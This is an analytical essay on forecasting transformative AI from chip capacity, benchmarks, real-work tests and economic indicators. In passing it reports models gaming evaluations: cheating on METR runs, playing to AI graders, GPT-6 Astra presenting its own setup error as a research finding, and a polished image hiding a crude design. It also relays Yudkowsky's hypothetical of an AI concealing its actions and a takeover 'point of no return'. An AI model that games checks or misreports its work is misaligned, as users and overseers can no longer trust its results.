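An agent keeps a long history of its work in memory and returns to it at every step. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that a chip can therefore run out of memory while much of its computing power sits idle. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agents a chip can serve at once, assuming that each agent has a history of 262,000 tokens already in memory and needs to process about 1,000 new tokens per request. Besides FLOP, the estimate depends on how much memory the chip has, how quickly it can read that memory, and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips.

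*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language news report, covers Epoch AI's estimate that the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2- to 5.1-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the capacity to run agents in mid-2026 but only half of the raw computing power. By the index, the GB300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, can do eight times as much agent work as the older H200.

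The gap for forecasts based on FLOP is a factor of nearly 1.8 in one year. It matters most in models such as GATE, where AI's economic effect depends on how many digital workers the world's chips can run. A forecaster who assumed that the number of digital workers grew in line with FLOP would have underestimated it. The same mistake can affect estimates of training, because models generate many attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, which is the same kind of work as answering users. FLOP is still a reasonable measure of the main training run.

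The 4.6-fold figure describes one workload, and for short questions the gap between raw computing power and useful capacity would probably be smaller. It also measures theoretical output. When Epoch AI checked the index with a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of the predicted output. Growth will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the growth of the whole stock, and Nvidia's next system should provide only about 2.2 times as much capacity per chip as the GB300.

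### What would settle the question

A larger study could repeat Gundlach and colleagues' experiments at a larger scale, training an old design and a modern one, each on old data and on modern data, and comparing the four results at several sizes. This would show how much of the gain comes from better algorithms, how much comes from better data, and whether either gain grows with compute. At the 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in Cotra's template, a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs $2.5 million, so all four runs at that size would cost about $10 million. That is expensive for a university, but it is 1% of the budget of a company that spends a billion dollars on one model.

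The experiment wouldn't cover reinforcement learning or test-time compute, which have contributed much of the progress since 2024. To measure their effects, researchers would need companies to publish how much compute they use for each stage of training and how a model's scores change with more test-time compute. Researchers could then estimate separate slopes for the main training run, reinforcement learning and test-time compute. In its review, Epoch AI identifies training after the main run as a large gap in the evidence, because little public data exists on how much compute it uses.

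A slowdown in the growth of training compute would be the strongest test. If the ECI kept rising 14 points a year while training runs stayed the same size, forecasters could reject the idea that algorithms need scale to keep improving. If it rose much more slowly, forecasts that assume steady algorithmic progress would need later dates. Experiments would be more useful to forecasters, though, because the results could be available before the slowdown began.

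## Do benchmark scores track useful work?

Even if every tenfold increase in compute raised benchmark scores by the same amount, forecasters could use that trend to predict an economic transformation only if models with higher scores also did more useful work.

A model can score well on a benchmark and still rarely match professionals on paid projects. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. On a set of real freelance projects, human evaluators found its work as good as the paid professional's only 15.8% of the time. The two figures partly measure different skills, because the projects include video, architecture and jewellery design as well as code, but a forecast for the whole economy needs to cover that wider range.

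### How scores and usefulness come apart

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. A program can check whether code runs correctly, but not whether a report answers the question the client had in mind. Reinforcement learning is also better suited to easily graded tasks, so benchmarks tend to cover the work at which models improve fastest. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that designers often calibrate benchmarks to what earlier models could do rather than what people do.

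Developers also sometimes train models to do well on specific benchmarks because customers compare models by their scores, though this isn't necessarily dishonest. Answers can end up in the training data too, because many benchmark problems are on public websites where companies collect text.

Benchmark questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, whereas an employee has to find out which spreadsheet is current and who will read the report. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) illustrates the kind of judgment this takes. Mollick asked Anthropic's newest model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless, and when the model tried to liven it up, it produced a children's game. The model corrected each problem within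 minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but it had noticed none of them itself.

Models can score well without doing the work, as METR found when it checked its time-horizon runs for cheating. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

### What an audit of SWE-bench Verified found

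SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding problems from real software projects. A model edits the code, and automated tests check whether the problem is fixed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these, the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

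The two faults push scores in opposite directions. The faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. In the extreme case, they would accept only the fix the project's own programmers wrote. An excellent programmer who solved all 500 problems in her own way would then score 84%, while a model that had memorised the original fixes would score 100%. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory.

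Leaked answers can affect trends in scores as well as their levels. They may be one reason time horizons based on SWE-bench Verified grew so much faster than those based on METR's own tasks, because newer models have had more chances to see the problems. SWE-bench Pro has both a public and a commercial set of problems, so a model that does much better on the public set may have seen the answers.

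### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI can do jobs that clients have paid for. For its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025), Scale AI worked with the Center for AI Safety to collect 550 finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240 that were complete and of professional quality. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and paid $200. All but ten are private, which makes leaks less likely.

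An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Trained evaluators then compare the result with the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects where the evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* reports that Manus, the best agent when the benchmark was released, automated 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or about 1.2%, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. About 46% of the failed submissions were below professional quality, 36% were incomplete or malformed, and some had both faults.

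Rates have risen quickly since then, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The number of projects is calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Scale AI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
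| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Fable 5's figure is fairly reliable. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, based on only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

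Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3% needs more caution, because Anthropic sells the model and did not say alongside the figure who graded the work. Automated judges can inflate scores. The Center for AI Safety tuned one to agree with human graders on older models, which had an automation rate of 3.3%, but it then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, two to three times the human figures. If Anthropic used a similar judge, Fable 5.2's true rate could be as low as 14%. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic's 17.9% for Fable 5.1 is only slightly above the rate human graders gave its predecessor, and an inflated method would probably have produced a larger jump there too.

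The automated judge also exaggerated the trend. It made Opus 4.8 look nearly six times as good as the older models, when people found it about two and a half times as good. The error grew with newer models, because checking the work required skills that agents lack. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that the real design was crude.

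Some of the rise also comes from changes to the test. The Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. An agent that spent the full $150 on every project would cost about $950 per accepted project at a 15.8% success rate, compared with an average price of $633 for the human freelancers. At Fable 5.2's success rate, it would cost about $360 per accepted project.

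A higher automation rate can do nothing for productivity until it passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job takes a person t = 8 hours, that checking the AI's attempt takes c = 1 hour, and that the person starts again whenever the attempt fails. The expected time is

hours = c + (1 − p) × t

where p is the automation rate. At 2.5%, the job takes 8.8 hours and AI is a waste of time. At 15.8% it takes 7.7 hours, and at 41.3% it takes 5.7, so the person works about 1.4 times as fast. AI starts to help only when p exceeds c/t, which here is 12.5%. Under these assumptions, all the progress before mid-2026 would have been invisible in the output of firms that checked AI's work and redid its failures.

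The Remote Labor Index also shows a limit to what forecasters can infer from time horizons. Agents did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A horizon of a working week on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean AI can do most jobs that take a week.

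The index also has weaknesses. It covers 240 projects, so the margin of error on Fable 5.2's rate is about six percentage points either way, and the models scoring between 17.9% and 21.3% are practically tied. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* has the quality rating "Not enough info".

### Broader tests and partial credit

Other developers' tests of professional work differ in which jobs they cover and how they are graded. OpenAI's GDPval selects tasks from industries according to their share of the economy, and experts from those industries grade the results. OpenAI also built an automated grader, but it agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. The newer GDPval v2 adds longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored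 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The test is internal, so outsiders can't check the result.

Agents' Last Exam uses no human judges. The computer scientist Dawn Song, quoted in *AI #172*, says that more than 300 experts supplied projects they had completed, in 55 occupations that involve no physical work, and that her team turned each into a task with objective grading. Objective grading makes the results easy to repeat, but it again favors work that a program can check.

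The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports that GPT-5.5 fully completed 24.0% of tasks and Fable 5 completed 22.0%. Their mean scores, which include partial credit, were 42.8% and 40.5%. Most agents passed none of the hardest tasks. The two models rank in the opposite order on the Remote Labor Index, which is also intended to measure useful work. There, Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5.

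By November, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on partial credit, at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while the leaderboard excluded nine tasks from Fable's score because a weaker model had answered them instead.

The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks GDPval and Agents' Last Exam cover the wrong jobs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields, and that many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and AI research, and omits industries such as government and real estate. When GDPx came out on 1 November 2026, the best model scored 12%. By the end of that month, GPT-6.2 Astra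 had scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%.

GDPx's scores understate some abilities because safety filters sometimes block the models from biology, cybersecurity and alignment tasks. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking without those fields. Which ranking is better depends on the forecast. A firm can't use an ability that a filter blocks, but the company that built the model may be able to use it to speed up its own research. GDPx's narrow choice of fields suits forecasts of automated research better than forecasts of economic growth.

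### Epoch's attempts to automate its own staff

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which it is well placed to grade because it already knows what standard it expects. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand his tasks over to AI, but it failed all of them. He expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Epoch then turned the exercise into a benchmark called the Epoch Automation Reports. It covers five categories of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Graders use a rubric of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% means Epoch could leave the task to AI.

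In October, Hong and colleagues reported that the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, but said they would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. The models tended to lose points on the harder parts. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

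Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit on other models' responses too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, which is worse than having no report. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to copy but designed a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

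A rubric score can rise steadily for a long time before AI finishes much work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has ten requirements, the model meets each with the same probability, and its successes are independent:

| Average rubric score | Tasks that meet all ten requirements |
| --- | --- |
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

AI finishes little more work when its benchmark score rises from 65% to 80%, but much more when it rises from 90% to 99%. In practice, failures cluster on the hard requirements, so AI might finish even less at 90% than the table implies, and people would still have to fix those parts.

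In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with those two models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

This result is a little less damning than it sounds, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps doing this, models could fail every remaining task while AI takes over a growing share of the job. Forecasters should therefore count the tasks removed as well as the average score on the rest.

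### Misleading, or early?

This gap could mean that companies are learning to raise benchmark scores faster than they make models useful. If so, the gap would widen, and a forecaster who extends the trend in scores would predict the date of an event that changes little. But the gap could also mean that models do well first on clean, checkable tasks and later on messy ones. Scores would then still rise before useful work does, and a forecaster would only have to add the delay.

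To tell whether benchmarks mislead or are an early sign of useful work, researchers need to score the same models on a broad benchmark index and on private work tasks graded by people, with the same tools and budget for every model. If benchmarks mislead, models with higher index scores will do little better on the tasks, or each extra point will add less than the last. If benchmarks are an early sign, models with the same index score will do about the same amount of useful work, whichever company built them.

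We can make a rough version of this comparison with the ECI and the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5's automation rate comes from a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article. The ECI figure in GPT-5.5's row is for GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of the model.

| Model | ECI | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 159 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 20.8% |

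The models rank in the same order on both measures. Because an automation rate can't exceed 100%, it is easier to compare the odds (successes divided by failures). The odds rose about 15-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, doubling with every 4.3 points on the index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, they would double every three to four months.

That supports the view that benchmarks are an early indicator, but the fit is loose. A line through GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra predicts 6.8% for GPT-5.5, close to the real figure, but only 9% for Fable 5, which did much better. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are two points apart on the index, but Fable 5 finished more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5. The index seems reasonable for judging progress over a year, but poor for choosing between models released a few months apart.

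The change in test conditions also exaggerates the link. If better tools and larger budgets alone doubled the odds of success, each further doubling of the odds would take nearly six points instead of 4.3. The Center for AI Safety could measure this effect by rerunning GPT-5 with the new setup. At its usual limit of $50 a project, the computing would cost at most $12,000, and the test would also take evaluators' time.

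On the same line, Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3% corresponds to an ECI score of about 173. If the model's actual score is well below that, usefulness has started to rise faster than the index, and the delay is shrinking. If it is well above, the index has risen faster than usefulness.

Nobody can yet measure whether the delay is steady, because that requires several tests of real work that AI has already passed, each paired with an earlier benchmark. Epoch's chart-making task is one such case. If the relationship between the indices holds, going from Fable 5.2's 41% to 90% on the Remote Labor Index would take another 16 points on the other index, or a little over a year of progress.

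Even then, AI would have automated only self-contained projects. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes work that is physical, requires direct contact with clients or produces results that take a long time to judge. Mollick makes a similar distinction when he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. His definition covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer, which he points out are just one part of most jobs.

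## Do economic measures move too late to warn?

Even when AI can do a job well, economic statistics register it only after firms have bought the AI, changed how their staff work and sold more as a result. A measure can warn people only if that delay is shorter than the time they have left:

W = L − D

The warning a measure gives is the time from the first widely useful AI to the event people want warning of, minus the delay before the measure responds. Davidson's median estimate for takeoff, from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, is 2.9 years. A measure that responds within six months of the 20% mark would give about two years and five months' warning. One that takes four years would respond more than a year after full automation became possible. If takeoff lasted 12.5 years, at the slow end of his range, the measure with the four-year delay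 would give more than eight years' warning. Whether economic measures move too late therefore depends as much on the length of takeoff as on how quickly they respond.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that growth in world output is a poor guide both to when powerful AI will arrive and to how fast takeoff will be. The date he cares about is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. His argument has three steps:

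1. World output will speed up because AI can do new things, and only after firms have deployed it. He compares forecasting AI from growth to forecasting fossil-fuel use from the trend in global temperature.
2. The point of no return would also result from new AI abilities. These may be different abilities, such as skill at politics or persuasion, and they may take a different amount of time to have their effect.
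3. Growth is a good stand-in for the point of no return only if both sets of abilities arrive together and both delays are about equally long. He thinks anyone who expects that has to show why.

He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first. AI has to be cheaper than workers before it can speed up the whole economy, but a political faction could benefit from a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run. New factories take years to build, and power can change hands in that time, as it did when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would add little to output.

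His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this example, and a different one could point the other way.

An obvious objection is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so growth should pick up at least a little before a point of no return. Kokotajlo replies that speeding up growth might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, and that AI able to do so much could plausibly also bring about a point of no return. That is possible, but he picked the 30% figure only for illustration. He claims only that growth and the point of no return are loosely connected, and accepts that faster growth could come first. His argument shows that steady growth is weak reassurance,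 but it doesn't show that growth will speed up too late to serve as a warning.

### Christiano's four-year doubling

Paul Christiano defended the opposite expectation in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling starts. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Growth would then average about 19% a year for four years before it reached 100%, and about 9% a year for eight years before it reached 41%.

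Kokotajlo checked for AI Impacts whether the world economy had ever accelerated faster than Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff allows. He found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates of output that long ago are very rough, but every later acceleration was slow by that definition.

Christiano argues that developers will have very powerful AI before they have incredibly powerful AI. If the later system could double output in a year, the earlier one might raise growth to 50%, and he expects the two to arrive years apart. Human intelligence appeared abruptly by evolutionary standards, but he points out that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build technology. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more smoothly.

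In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected world output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ended the world. He argued that a system with 95% of the final technology might have less than 10% of its effect. For example, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason not to act until it could hide everything. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from showing up in the growth figures. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy accounted for the rest of the wait.

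Companies have sold steadily more useful AI for years, as Christiano expected, but world economic growth has so far stayed on trend, as Yudkowsky expected.

Growth can also give a short warning when AI progress is perfectly smooth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and triples every year while the rest grows 3%:

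| Year | AI part | Everything else | Growth of the whole economy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 102.9 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 106.0 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 109.2 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 112.4 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 115.8 | 16% |
| 6 | 72.9 | 119.3 | 37% |
| 7 | 218.7 | 122.9 | 78% |

This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, but overall growth looks close to normal for three years and passes 30% only two or three years later. Tracking the AI part alone would have shown the tripling in the first year. If the AI part grew tenfold a year instead, the whole economy would double in one year before completing a four-year doubling.

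Christiano's four-year doubling would also come too late to warn of transformative AI as Cotra defines it. It implies growth of 19% a year, just below her 20–30% range. Only the eight-year doubling, at about 9% a year, would come clearly earlier.

### Why output lags behind capability

Firms usually have to reorganise before a new technology pays off. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 staff make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI, so output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls 10%. The next year all 100 are back on production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the firm is really only 20% more productive than before the change.

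National accounts mostly leave out investment in retraining and new ways of working. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms prepare to use AI, and can be too high afterwards. Flat productivity figures could mean either that AI has little effect or that firms are still preparing to use it.

Regulation is another source of delay. In 2023, Dourado examined four large American industries in *Heretical thoughts on AI* and found that AI didn't address what held them back. Land-use rules limit housing, permits and lawsuits delay energy projects, and political disputes block changes to transport. In medicine, he cites a rise in clinical trial costs from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. AI can enter the media industry freely, but he estimates that media makes up only about 2% of world output.

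Governments might relax such rules if they saw other countries growing at 20%. However, growth would already have taken off somewhere by then, so relaxing the rules could speed up the spread of AI but could not make the first signal appear earlier.

Falling prices limit growth in a different way. Suppose a household spends half its income on things AI can make and half on things it can't, and always buys both in the same proportions. If the AI-made things become ten times cheaper, the household can buy about 1.8 times as much of everything. If they become 10,000 times cheaper, it can buy only about twice as much. The further improvement in AI barely raises the household's real income because nearly all its money now goes to things AI can't make.

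GDP leaves out some benefits. If someone fixes a tap with free advice from a chatbot, they are better off, but GDP loses the plumber's fee. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that better health and clean energy could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. These gains may never appear in GDP, however long forecasters wait for the data.

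### From use to output in 2026

AI's effect shrinks at each step from use to output. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Willison (2026) averaged six surveys at a time in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, up from around 30% in February. Between 21% and 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees did.

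This series is hard to compare over time because the Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 12% of large firms said yes that September. It then asked about AI used in any business function, so an apparent tripling in a year reflects both new users and the broader question. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order.

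AI use is often light. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in those hours, it would save them less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

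The executives did expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to see in national statistics.

Profits show a similar gap. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

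Small firms are more enthusiastic. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme, 86% used AI (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Of those users, 93% reported a positive effect, but only 18% had fully integrated AI into their core operations. These owners chose to join a training programme, so they are probably keener on new tools than most, and a "positive effect" can be much too small to measure as a gain in productivity.

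### What happened to the extra code

Software should show gains first, because AI is most advanced there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured in pull requests, which are batches of code changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check.

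The study used records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 to compare each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. It used developers who had not started, or whose use had not changed, to estimate what would have happened anyway. Output rose about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising with practice. The company came close to its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

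The gain did not come mainly from longer hours or from splitting work into smaller pieces. But reviewers had to handle about twice as many pull requests each, and they increasingly approved code without comment. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did. Developers had to undo changes at about the same rate as before, which is some evidence that quality held up.

The company paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged staff to experiment, so ten months is probably faster than most firms would manage. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, and with stricter controls the estimated gain was closer to 1.5-fold than twofold. Pull requests are an intermediate product, so the study doesn't show that customers got twice as much software.

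Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra code further. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table below gives the combined effect of all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own:

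| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

They then checked four app marketplaces. More new apps were being released, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased, and a larger share of apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

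Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means human work limits output much more than under Davidson's best guess of two-thirds. With 0.25 in Davidson's formula, automating half of all tasks could multiply output by at most about 2.5, rather than eight. The models have different structures, so the comparison is rough, but it implies that AI would have a much smaller effect on growth until it can do the remaining human work as well.

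### The dispute over young workers

Employment could give an earlier signal than productivity if firms stop hiring before their output changes. In an August update to a Stanford study of AI and jobs, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers.

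Other surveys seem to contradict even the narrower finding. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% reported cuts and 5% reported new jobs. But PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off, and an owner who doesn't replace someone who left may well report no change.

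When firms hire fewer people, young people are affected most. If a firm with 100 staff normally replaces ten leavers a year with graduates and now replaces only eight, it has cut graduate hiring by 20% but its workforce by only 2%. Findings of a sharp fall in graduate hiring and of little change in total employment could therefore both be true.

The cause is still disputed. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic could also have reduced entry-level jobs in software, one of the occupations most exposed to AI. The AI explanation would be more convincing if the gap widened after better models came out and appeared in exposed occupations outside the technology industry. For now, the 19% gap is a plausible early sign, but too uncertain to use for predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

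### Economic measures that move early

The delays described so far affect output, profits and jobs. Investors and AI companies respond much sooner, because they act on what they expect AI to do. Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a "significantly better proxy" than world output. A reader's comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forum version of his essay, also suggests watching the share prices of companies such as Google.

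Valuations, capital spending and revenue in the AI industry have risen sharply, while productivity has not. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster.

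Not all economic data therefore come too late, but the fast measures have their own weaknesses. Valuations and investment reflect hopes that may be mistaken, and companies may build data centres because they fear falling behind a rival. Revenue is more reliable because customers have paid, but it misses any model that a company keeps for its own use.

The table ranks the measures roughly from fastest to slowest. For the slower measures, the delay starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

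| Measure | Estimated delay | Basis for the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valuations and share prices | Days to months, or none | Investors trade on expectations |
| Investment plans | None, and often a year ahead | Companies set budgets before they buy chips |
| AI companies' revenue | About four months | Anthropic's October filing covered sales up to June |
| Share of firms using AI | Under three weeks to publish, but years to spread | Census figures for the period to 4 October came out on 22 October |
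| Programmers' output | About ten months at a keen company | He and colleagues |
| Young workers' jobs | Under four years, if AI is the cause | The August 2026 estimate of the gap |
| Firms' profits and productivity | Over three years for most firms | Yotzov and colleagues |
| National productivity | Over three and a half years | Still neutral in the Stanford tracker in July 2026 |
| World output growth | Unknown, probably the longest | No visible effect yet |

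The delays in the lower half may be overestimated. Capable coding agents are much newer than ChatGPT, and a tool that wasn't very useful in 2023 could not have raised productivity however quickly firms adopted it. Even so, with a takeoff of about three years, the bottom three measures would probably give no usable warning, while revenue could give more than two years' notice.

### Findings that would settle it

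Researchers could measure how far economic data lag behind AI capability by studying single occupations. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* asks which figures would have shown computers replacing typists. GDP would not have, but the number of typists, their share of payroll and the price of a typed page probably would. Researchers could choose a present-day task, such as translating manuals, find the date when AI could do it to a professional standard, and record when prices, hours and jobs changed. If the delays were a year or less in many occupations, detailed economic data could warn in time even though national growth could not.

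A second test is whether the effect of AI still shrinks as much between writing code and releasing software. So far, better tools have not reduced this loss. According to Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, a little over a quarter as much. All the tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%, one-sixth as much. If that ratio starts to rise, AI is probably taking over the human stages that hold output back, and the delay should shorten. This could happen through a shift to automated review, as at the company He and colleagues studied, provided that quality stays steady.

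Surveys of firms offer a slower check. Executives expected a 1.4% productivity gain by 2029. If they report it a year or two early, firms are adopting AI faster than they planned. But if an Automated Coder arrives while national productivity still looks normal, economic output will have failed to warn of that milestone, though it might still warn of the wider transformation that Cotra defines.

Christiano's prediction will take longest to test. World output grew roughly 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, so a four-year doubling that started at the end of 2024 would need growth of about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. One that starts at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2030. If world output doubled within a single year before either four-year doubling was complete, people would have had less warning from growth than he expected. If growth climbed to 9% and stayed near that rate for several years,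 people would have the signal that Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky doubted would come.

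## How forecasts made since 2020 have fared

No median date forecast for transformative AI has arrived. Cotra's was about 2050 and Davidson's 2043, and even Kokotajlo's median for the narrower Automated Coder is 2028. Nobody can score the three-year takeoff that Davidson forecast for Open Philanthropy, because nobody has established that it has begun. For now, forecasters can check only intermediate quantities, such as the growth of compute, the length of task a model can finish and the revenue of AI companies. They could get all of these right and still have the wrong date, because the threshold they assumed for transformative AI might be wrong.

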